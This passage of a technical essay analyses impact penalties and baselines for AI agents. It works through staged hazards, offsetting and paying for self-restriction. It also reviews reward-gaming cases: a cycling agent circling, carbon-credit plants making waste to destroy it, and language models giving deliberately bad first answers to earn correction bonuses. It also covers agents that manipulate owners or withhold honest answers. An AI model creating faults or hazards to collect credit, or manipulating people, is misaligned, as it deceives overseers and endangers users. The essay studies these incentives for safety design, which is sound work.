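| Stepwise with full rollouts, truncated | −100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |
| Stepwise with full rollouts, absolute | −100 | 0 | −100 | −200 |
| Inaction baseline, truncated or absolute | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The one-step signed measure gives the agent a reward of 100 for every bend, because a no-op there would have wrecked the car. It gives no penalty for setting off, because a car that has just started moving has not hit anything yet. Driving therefore creates the hazard that the agent is rewarded for avoiding, so the agent prefers winding roads to straight ones and scores highest if it never arrives.

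With full rollouts, the results follow the front-door example. Under the signed measure, the agent loses reward when it sets off and regains the same amount when it parks. The truncated penalty doesn't return the lost reward, so the agent stays at home unless the trip is worth more than 100.

Krakovna and colleagues were worried about smaller damage along the way. Suppose the agent spills coffee in the car, a harm of 1, and a crash would have spilled it too. The stepwise penalty adds nothing for the coffee, or for anything else the crash would have ruined. The full-rollout signed measure also adds no penalty at the moment of the spill, since H is 100 before and after. But when the agent parks, H falls to 1 instead of 0, so the spill reduces the agent's credit from 100 to 99.

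Doing nothing is a usable point of comparison only if the agent can reach a state in which it can safely stop. A system that balances a power grid has no such state. If its inaction would sooner or later lead to a blackout with a harm of 1,000, H is 1,000 whether it keeps the grid running today or lets the blackout happen. The signed measure therefore gives it the same score either way, and only the task reward can make it keep the grid running. Lindner and colleagues consider choosing a safe baseline for continuous control an open problem that researchers have to solve before using impact penalties there.

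In the table, turning the wheel incurs no penalty under full rollouts because one crash is as bad as another. If a truncated penalty tracks objects separately, however, it penalizes each turn, which saves one tree but sends the predicted crash into the next. The second tree counts against the agent, and the first earns no credit. At 10 per tree, the penalties for 18 bends total 180. A reply to *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, a forum post about these penalties, notes that stepwise rollouts can penalize an agent repeatedly for staying on the road, while the inaction baseline does not.

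The inaction baseline works here because the agent started with a parked car. Lindner and colleagues point out that it also fails if the agent takes over from a human driver at speed. In that case, doing nothing leads to a wreck. A truncated penalty then lets the agent do up to 100 in damage without being penalized, while an absolute one penalizes it by 100 at every step the car stays intact. Once the agent has delivered its passenger and collected its reward, it could stop that penalty by wrecking the car. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) had already warned that if inaction leads to a bad outcome, an agent may avoid its objective, or may achieve it and then restore the bad outcome.

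### What the baseline is supposed to represent

Lindner and colleagues say a baseline should represent a safe policy, one that harms neither the environment nor the agent. Krakovna and colleagues use it only to filter out what would happen by default, whether or not that is safe, and their 2020 paper leaves the choice of default policy to later work.

The two views agree about the sushi on the belt but differ about the moving car. The filter is supposed to excuse the agent from the effects of other causes, but an agent that drove onto the winding road is the reason a no-op would lead to a crash. Lindner and colleagues seem right about this case, at least for a stepwise comparison.

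"Doing nothing" can also mean more than one thing. Armstrong and Levinstein, who proposed an early version of the inaction baseline, compare the world with one in which nobody ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues note that this differs from a world in which the agent is present but idle, because its presence alone can affect what people do. If a driver hands control of a car to the agent at speed, an idle agent crashes the car, whereas without any agent the human would still be driving.

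People also respond to a machine that does nothing. If a household robot stood still for a week, its owner would probably return it and buy another. A realistic inaction baseline for that robot would therefore include a different robot doing the housework, which is unlikely to be what the designer intended.

### Stopping the agent in mid-jump

An inaction rollout also gives the wrong penalty in Lindner and colleagues' example of a jumping agent, because in the rollout the agent does nothing after it jumps and so can't land safely. Suppose a robot jumps over a ditch and would do damage of 20 if it failed to put its legs out. The stepwise penalty for the jump is 20, even if the robot has never missed a landing. Lindner and colleagues propose that the rollout after the action follow the agent's own policy, while the baseline remains inaction.

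With a truncated penalty, this removes the charge for the jump and the charge of 100 for setting off in the car. With a signed measure, the same change lets a robot earn credit by staging hazards. Suppose a robot opens a gas valve, waits one step and then closes it, and the leak would do harm of 50 if the robot left it alone. The robot incurs no charge for opening the valve, because it already plans to close it. At the next step, the predicted harm is 50 under the baseline and zero under the plan, so the robot earns 50 for waiting. It then earns another 50 for closing the valve.

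A designer might try to fix this by rolling out the agent's plan after the no-op as well. The table gives the signed totals for the valve and the 20-step drive.

| Rollout after the agent's action | Rollout after the no-op | Opens, waits, closes valve | Drives the winding road |
|---|---|---|---|
| More no-ops | More no-ops | 0 | 0 |
| Agent's plan | More no-ops | +100 | +1,900 |
| Agent's plan | Agent's plan | 0 | +1,900 |

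The repair works for the valve, since closing it one step later does no harm, but not for the car, where missing a single step causes a crash that no later plan can undo.

Safety is another reason to keep the inaction rollout. People need to be able to switch an agent off at any moment, and a robot carrying boiling oil past a cot is dangerous if someone switches it off halfway. The inaction rollout penalizes that danger, while a rollout of the robot's plan assumes that the robot will reach the stove. For the jump, a penalty of 20 is too high if interruptions are rare and about right if the robot is likely to lose power in the air. Weighting the two rollouts by the chance of an interruption would be more accurate than using either alone, but the designer would have to estimate that chance.

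### Paying to restrict its own choices

In the door example, the agent would have given up reward to limit its own later choices. Stuart Armstrong argues that impact penalties cause this dynamic inconsistency more generally, and that others could exploit it by selling the agent restrictions that benefit nobody.

In his example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button. The penalty uses attainable utility with a single auxiliary reward, for reaching a red button. The robot starts seven moves from the red button. The direct route to the blue button takes eight moves, bringing the robot within three moves of the red button and then back to a distance of seven. A 46-move detour instead takes it as far as 30 moves from the red button.

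Suppose that the red button is worth 0.8ⁿ when it is n moves away. With the stepwise baseline, the robot pays for each change in this value, whether up or down, and most of the terms cancel. The direct route costs

2 · (0.8³ − 0.8⁷) ≈ 0.60

and the detour costs 2 · (0.8⁷ − 0.8³⁰) ≈ 0.42. Now let the robot block itself from moving south for 14 turns, when the last move to the red button is a move south. The earliest it could press the button is then turn 15, so blocking itself costs 0.8⁷ − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.17. After that, the direct route is free, because no step along it changes the earliest time at which the robot could press the red button. (The distances are Armstrong's, while the discount factor and the length of the block are illustrative.)

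The robot gives up the option of pressing the red button, which it would not have used, because having that option made its walk look like a series of large changes.

Armstrong extends the argument to the inaction and starting-state baselines. Only the robot moves in this world, so both baselines place it at its starting point, seven turns from the red button. The penalty at each step depends on how much the current distance differs from seven. A restriction that kept the red button always seven turns away would remove the penalty, so the robot would give up some reward for such a restriction.

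One objection is that a stepwise penalty depends only on the current state and action, and an agent that maximizes such a reward is normally consistent over time. The example avoids this objection by treating the block as outside the environment. If the designer includes the block in the state, the robot's choice becomes ordinary planning and the formal inconsistency disappears, but the robot still has an incentive to restrict its own future actions, which the designer did not intend.

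Krakovna replied that time-inconsistency points to a key problem in measuring impact, and that a solution should not bring back interference or offsetting. Another reader suggested that the restriction is sometimes welcome, since an agent that gives up options to gain power in only one narrow respect may be safer than one that gains power in general.

The exact signed measure of harm avoids this particular problem. H depends on what happens if the agent does nothing, and an agent that does nothing uses none of its options. Blocking a move that the agent will never make leaves H unchanged, so the robot gains nothing by blocking it.

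### Charging an agent for other people's reactions

Comparing outcomes with "doing nothing" is also difficult because people may act differently when the agent does nothing. If the agent rescues a vase and the owner then puts flowers in it, the inaction baseline penalizes the agent for the flowers, but the stepwise baseline does not. Researchers call an agent "clingy" if its penalty covers other people's actions and so gives it a reason to control them. A stepwise comparison reduces clinginess by not attributing people's later choices to the agent.

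In an early discussion of clinginess, Krakovna pointed out that an agent that isn't penalized for what people do in response to its actions has an incentive to bring about effects through people instead of directly. She also doubted that penalizing the agent for people's reactions would lead it to stop people from acting, since that would itself be a large effect. The penalty might instead make the agent avoid undue influence, which would be good.

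She suggested that the real trade-off is between avoiding offsetting and discouraging manipulation. The stepwise comparison probably avoids offsetting but doesn't discourage manipulation, while the inaction baseline discourages manipulation but can lead to offsetting. She wondered whether combining the two comparisons could avoid both problems, but did not propose a way to do it.

Effects that pass through a helper system can escape a stepwise comparison too, as *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* argues.

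For staged hazards, the arithmetic depends on whether the forecast includes people's reactions. Suppose a robot makes a misleading remark that gives its owner a 40% chance of opening a gas valve, and the leak would do harm of 50. An exact H rises by 20 when the robot speaks. If the owner opens the valve, the robot earns 50 for closing it and is 30 ahead. If she leaves it alone, the robot is 20 behind. Weighted by their probabilities, these outcomes average zero.

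If the forecast leaves out people's choices, the remark costs nothing and the robot gains 20 on average.

Including people's reactions creates a different problem. A robot that truthfully tells a climber the weather is good makes her more likely to climb, which raises H. The robot would lose credit for an honest answer, so it would have an incentive to withhold it. The baseline can't determine which kinds of influence are acceptable, so the designer has to decide.

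### Replacing the no-op

The cancellation of charges and refunds never depended on the default being inaction. Let P be any fixed policy, and let H_P(s) be the total harm to expect if the agent follows P from state s on. While the agent follows P, H_P doesn't change on average. If the designer compares each action with what P would have done, the credits over a job add up on average to

H_P(s₀) − H_P(s_T)

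for the same reason as before. A designer can therefore replace the no-op without making staged hazards profitable, under the same conditions of exact forecasts and no discounting. The same fixed policy has to supply both the comparison action and the rest of both rollouts. Rolling out the agent's plan after its own action and no-ops after the baseline breaks this rule, which is why the robot with the valve earned 100.

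Lindner and colleagues suggest using a policy that experts know to be safe as the default, though they warn that designing one takes time and isn't always feasible. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues mention following the road, but say this default is hard to define independently of the task. If the default is a driver who follows the road and parks safely, H_P is zero throughout the trip. Setting off and turning the wheel then incur no penalty, and spilling the coffee immediately incurs a penalty of 1.

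The choice of expert also changes what counts as a rescue. Suppose a leak would cause 50 units of harm if left open, and the expert would close any leak in time.

| What the robot does | Default of doing nothing | Default of closing leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a valve and closes it | 0 | 0 |
| Opens a valve and leaves it open | −50 | −50 |
| Closes a found leak | +50 | 0 |
| Ignores a found leak | 0 | −50 |

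In both columns, closing a leak the robot has found is worth 50 more than ignoring it, so the robot has the same reason to act. With the expert as the default, closing the leak is a duty and earns nothing extra. Closing it also no longer counts as interference, because the formal definition covers only departures from the default. But if the expert would leave the climber alone, her risk remains in H_P and the robot still earns 10 for hiding her rope.

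Under the expert default, a robot that opens a valve receives no penalty until it is too late for the expert to close the valve. If somebody switches the robot off before then, the leak continues and the robot is never penalized for it. Doing nothing is the better default for hazards that would remain if the robot were interrupted.

In the discussion of Vika's post, Turner suggested training a simpler policy and using it as the default in each state, so that the default would reflect what normally happens. This could spare the designer from writing the expert policy by hand. But a simple policy may have learned to knock over vases on its way to the goal, and the agent would then receive no penalty for doing the same.

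Another possible point of comparison is what people expected the agent to do, which fits how people ordinarily talk about impact. Drivers have a huge effect on everyone else on the road just by staying awake if the alternative is suddenly doing nothing, and they add to traffic if the alternative is never leaving the garage. But people expect others to drive normally, so they notice an effect only when somebody falls asleep at the wheel. Krakovna objected that this point of comparison requires a great deal of information from people, and that a person's expectations may not be consistent.

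Unlike a fixed policy, expectations also change with the agent's behaviour. Suppose a careless robot has led its owner to expect a leak on half of all days, at a harm of 50 each. The expected harm at the start of a day is then 25, so the robot earns 25 for a day when it only leaves the valves alone. It was penalised for its early carelessness, but after enough days the credit exceeds the penalties. A designer could prevent this by fixing the expectations before the robot starts work.

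Comparing probabilities instead of two particular histories addresses a different fault in the no-op. Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, small actions can change almost everything that follows, including the weather. Any action then makes the world very different from the one in which the agent did nothing, so the agent receives a large penalty even for walking across a room. Better forecasting makes this worse, because the agent can foresee more of the differences. A coarser description of the world helps somewhat, but it still includes the weather.

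Averaging over disturbances that the agent did not cause removes most of these differences, because walking across a room barely changes the probability of a storm. Holding chance events fixed is still the stricter test in a simulator. Outside one, chaos makes it hard to say which chance events would have been the same, so averages seem more practical.

For a staged leak, the change makes little difference, because H is already an average and a non-negative penalty never rewards the agent. Probabilities also don't help the driver on the winding road, where a no-op still leads to a crash with probability close to 1.

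## Cases in which paying for removal produced the thing removed

The gains from staging hazards have so far only been calculated, but people in other settings have paid for progress, clean-up and correction and recorded the results.

### A bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. The agent rode in circles because it earned reward for moving towards the goal and was not penalized for moving away.

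Suppose an agent on a bicycle earns 1 for each metre it moves toward a goal 1,000 metres away, so riding straight there earns 1,000. If it instead rides in a circle 40 metres across, it gets about 40 metres closer on one half of each lap and 40 metres further away on the other, so each lap earns 40. After 25 laps it has earned as much as it would for arriving, and it can keep circling. Subtracting 1 for each metre it moves away would reduce the reward for every lap to zero and leave the direct route at 1,000.

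The bicycle example is the extreme case of unequal rates. It also shows that an agent can find, by trial and error, a loop that keeps earning reward, without anyone telling it how the reward works. But distance from a goal endangers nobody, and the reward was there to speed up learning. The example is therefore evidence about how credits add up, but little evidence about how an agent would treat real hazards.

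### Carbon credits for destroying a waste gas

HFC-23 is a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. A tonne of it warms the climate as much as 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, according to Carbon Market Watch's campaign briefing *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010). Under the Kyoto Protocol's Clean Development Mechanism, projects in developing countries earned one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the air. Destroying a tonne of HFC-23 therefore earned thousands of credits, which industrialized countries could then use.

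Destroying HFC-23 cost less than €1 per credit, while the price of a credit peaked above €24 in 2008, according to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*. At that price, destroying a tonne of the gas could bring in about €280,000 and cost less than €11,700. Carbon Market Watch estimated that the credits brought in up to five times as much profit as selling the refrigerant.

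Calel (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, describes the scheme's basic safeguards against abuse, which were mainly meant to establish a realistic baseline (the emissions to expect without the project). The rules limited how much HCFC-22 production could count towards credits, based partly on a plant's output between 2001 and 2004.

Plants seem to have produced HCFC-22 up to the limit eligible for credits. The environmental campaign group EIA (2010) reported that production at several plants matched this limit every year. Before the credits were available, production at these plants had been lower or more variable. The World Bank, which had invested in the credits, defended the crediting method.

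Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, provides more careful evidence. Using data from the registered projects, he found that plants produced significantly less waste HFC-23 in periods when they could not claim credits for it. Demand for refrigerant is a poor explanation for this drop, though it can explain why a plant makes more refrigerant over the years.

This failure resembles the bicycle's, in that a plant received credits for destroying the gas but faced no matching charge for making it. The limit on eligible production capped what a plant could gain but did not remove the incentive. The list of approved hazards, discussed earlier, set a similar cap, since the robot could never earn credit for more danger than was present at the start of the job. Unlike the robot's cap, a plant's cap depended partly on its own past output.

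According to Carbon Pulse, some plants had increased production during the baseline years and later received too many credits. The larger baseline was worth money to them, but they may have increased production just to meet demand.

Schneider proposed an ambitious emission benchmark as the baseline for HFC-23. Suppose a plant makes 3 tonnes of waste for every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, and the benchmark allows credit for only 1. The plant then earns no extra credit by letting the waste rise to 4 tonnes. But it still earns credit for 1 tonne with every extra 100 tonnes of refrigerant, so a limit on total production is still necessary.

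How much the incentive harmed the climate is disputed. The CDM awarded more than 540 million credits to 19 HFC-23 projects, about a third of all the credits it issued. The analysis reported by Carbon Pulse found that some projects received too many credits and others too few, and that these errors may have cancelled out. This matters for judging the scheme as a climate policy, but it does not show that plants ignored the incentive, because one plant could have made extra waste for credit while another received too few credits.

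### Russian plants after the safeguards came off

In June 2011 a European Commission regulation restricted the use of credits from industrial-gas projects in the EU's carbon market. That same year, projects in Russia loosened the limits on the credits they could earn. These projects operated under Joint Implementation, another Kyoto mechanism, and destroyed HFC-23 or sulphur hexafluoride, an even more potent greenhouse gas.

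Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss found that three large projects removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011 and then raised their waste gas output to unprecedented levels, according to Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts*. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* names KCKK Polymer in the Kirov region as one of the plants and reports dramatic increases between 2008, when crediting began, and 2013.

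Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) adds that output of the plants' main product did not rise correspondingly. This makes Russia a stronger case than the CDM, because a plant that was only meeting demand would have made more product along with more waste. The timing also suggests that the plants made waste to earn credits, since the increase came when the safeguards were lifted.

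Kollmuss said in The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like ‘printing money’* that the researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts. Michael Yulkin of Russia's Environmental Investment Centre rejected the claims.

Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin (2015), in *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?*, estimated that about three-quarters of all Joint Implementation credits probably did not represent additional reductions. Using these credits may have raised global emissions by about 600 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. These estimates cover every type of project, so they don't measure the amount of gas that plants made in order to destroy it.

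For designers of AI systems, the Russian case is a warning about rules that the credited party can change, since a cap on refunds works only while the agent cannot edit it. The comparison is limited because managers can read a crediting rule and work out in advance what it pays, whereas a reinforcement learning agent has to come across the behaviour that earns credit during training or planning. Firms also answer to shareholders, regulators and courts, and no one subtracted an impact penalty from their profits.

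### A bonus for correcting a first answer

Language-model training is a closer comparison, because the learner is a trained system and researchers can vary the reward. Models often do badly when asked to check their own work. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) found that Gemini 1.5 Flash answered 52.6% of a set of mathematics problems correctly at first, but only 41.4% after a chance to correct itself.

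Their training method, SCoRe, has the model answer a problem, read an instruction to fix any error, and answer again. Let r₁ be 1 if the first answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let r₂ be the same for the second answer. Each answer earns its own r, and the second also earns a bonus of

α(r₂ − r₁)

with α = 10. Kumar and colleagues added the bonus because ordinary training had taught models to give their best answer first and then leave it alone.

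If we add up the rewards for both answers, a deliberate mistake looks very attractive:

| First answer | Second answer | Reward for right answers | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | +10 | 11 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −10 | −9 |

Here, the penalty for making a right answer wrong equals the reward for correcting a wrong one. The problem is that the bonus doesn't penalize an error in the model's first answer, because there is no earlier answer to compare it with.

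A designer could close the gap by adding α(r₁ − r₀) to the first answer's reward, where r₀ is a fixed starting value. The r₁ terms in the two bonuses would then cancel, as in potential-based shaping, and the sum of the bonuses would depend only on the second answer. With r₀ = 0, two right answers would earn 12 in total, and a wrong answer followed by a right one would earn 11.

Kumar and colleagues avoided the problem differently, by setting the discount factor to zero so that training credited each answer only with its own reward. A right first answer earns 1 whatever comes later, so the bonus gives the model no reason to start with a mistake. The first answer's reward, r₁, is already fixed when the model gives its second answer, so the bonus only makes a right second answer worth 11 instead of 1. In an earlier stage of training, they also kept the model's first answers close to those of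 the original model.

They tried a discount factor of 0.8 as well, with α reduced to 1. The model settled into leaving its answers alone, but this setting would not have rewarded deliberate mistakes in any case. The credit for the first answer was

r₁ + 0.8(r₂ + r₂ − r₁) = 0.2r₁ + 1.6r₂

in which a right first answer still counts in the model's favour. With α at 10, the weight on r₁ would have been 1 − 0.8 × 10 = −7. A mistake pays in this sense whenever α is above 1 divided by the discount factor, provided that the model can still get the second answer right.

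SCoRe's results show no clear sign of deliberate mistakes. In mathematics, 60.0% of first answers were correct both with and without the bonus, while the bonus raised the share of correct second answers from 62.6% to 64.4%. In a coding test, the share of correct first answers fell from 53.7% for the original model to 52.4% with SCoRe, and the share of correct second answers rose from 56.7% to 64.6%.

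### Bad charts first, good charts second

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded in *MM-ReCoder* what can happen without that separation. Their model is given a picture of a chart and writes a program to reproduce it. It then receives the result, or an error message if the program failed, and writes a second version. In the setting that went wrong, the first chart earned no reward for its quality. The reward for the whole exchange was the quality of the second chart, from 0 to 1, plus 0.1 if it was better than the first.

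Their comparison gives scores out of 100:

| Weight on first chart | Bonus for improvement | First chart | Second chart | Charts that improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 3.4% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 87.5% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 2.2% |

With the bonus, the share of first programs that ran fell from 91.8% to 64.5%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model exploited the reward by intentionally producing very poor first attempts. The figures show that training produced faults for the model to repair, but they can't establish intention. The second charts improved by only 0.4 points, so nearly all the apparent gain in self-correction came from worse first attempts.

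This is the clearest measured case of the mechanism in a trained language model. The attempt that created the fault received credit for the repair, and creating the fault carried no penalty. The case still differs from a staged hazard because a bad chart endangers nobody, a second attempt was guaranteed, and the reward was part of the task. The experiment therefore cannot show whether an impact penalty would have stopped the behaviour, or whether an agent would take the same risk where a failed repair does lasting damage.

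Giving the first chart a weight of 0.5 largely stopped the behaviour, although the formula still leaves a small loophole. Making the first chart worse by 0.02 lowers the model's reward by 0.01 but can earn it the full bonus of 0.1. In practice, the model repeated its first program 55.6% of the time and rarely improved anything. Tang and colleagues attribute this repetition to the original model's weakness at correcting itself, which makes changing a working program not worth the risk. A bonus proportional to the improvement would close the loophole, as long as its weight was below the first chart's.

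The preferred method drops the bonus. For each picture, the model writes one first program and eight corrections of it, and training compares the corrections only with each other. All eight start from the same chart, so a worse first chart gives none of them an advantage. A further stage trains both attempts on the quality of the second chart. After that stage, the first charts scored 83.7 and the second charts 86.0, and 12.1% of charts improved.

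### When a wrong answer is worth more than a right one

A reward can weaken the incentive to be right at first even without a bonus. *Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), which deals with models that answer questions about videos, works out by how much. Let ρ be the chance that a second look repairs a wrong answer and δ the chance that it spoils a right one. If only the final answer earns reward, a right first answer leads to an expected reward of 1 − δ and a wrong one to ρ, so being right at first is worth

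1 − ρ − δ

Suppose a model corrects a wrong first answer with probability ρ = 0.6 and spoils a right one with probability δ = 0.1. If it is rewarded for its final answer, being right at first raises its expected reward by only 0.3. If it is rewarded only for improvement, a right first answer earns −0.1 on average and a wrong one earns 0.6, so being right at first lowers its expected reward by 0.7. In the experiments, training on the final answer turned reflection from a net loss into a net gain, while first-answer accuracy stayed flat.

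For genuine errors, ρ may be small. SCoRe's model repaired only 14.5% of its wrong first answers in mathematics. A planted error should be much easier to repair, because the model could have given the right answer in the first place. Estimates of ρ from genuine errors therefore probably understate the incentive to plant errors.

*M3-AD* (2026), a method for spotting faults in industrial products, has a reward term that, taken alone, favours starting with a mistake. The model earns a positive reward from this term only when reflection turns a wrong judgement into a right one. A right judgement with no reflection earns zero. Reflection that brings no improvement is penalised, and the penalty is larger if it spoils a right judgement. That larger penalty doesn't discourage starting with a mistake, because a model that does so has no right judgement to spoil.

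Other designers have tried to avoid rewarding the initial error when they reward its repair. *Self-Correcting Code Generation Using Small Language Models* (2025) warns that a model rewarded only for the difference between two attempts may do worse on the first, so its method accumulates reward across attempts. In *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025), a model that fails writes a reflection on what went wrong and tries again. If it then succeeds, training rewards only the words of the reflection. *ScRPO* (2025) collects wrong solutions and likewise rewards only the correction.

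These designs remove the direct reward for a bad first attempt, but training can still affect first attempts indirectly because the same model produces both attempts. *Confident First, Reflective Second* points out that training on reflections can shift first answers, including answers to questions that were not in the training sample.

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) also report seeing the exploit in their own code, but they give no figures. Their model answers a question, argues against its answer, rules on that argument and answers again. Under their published reward, a right first answer earns 1, a right final answer 1 and a correct ruling 0.4, for a total of 2.4. If the first answer and the argument against it are both wrong, a right final answer counts double, so the total is again 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. A deliberate mistake in the first answer can therefore earn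 as much as a right first answer but no more, and it leaves the model with more to correct.

First answers improved in their experiments, with accuracy rising from 53.3% to 55.6% on one base model, Qwen3-8B, and from 27.0% to 36.9% on another, Gemma-2 9B. Abbasloo and Cheng also retrained both models with SCoRe, keeping α at 10, and first-answer accuracy reached 55.3% on Qwen and 32.9% on Gemma. The Gemma figure is below the roughly 37% that other training methods achieved, which might suggest some pressure towards worse first answers. But the three SCoRe runs on Gemma varied widely, and SCoRe spends half of its training keeping first answers close to the original model's.
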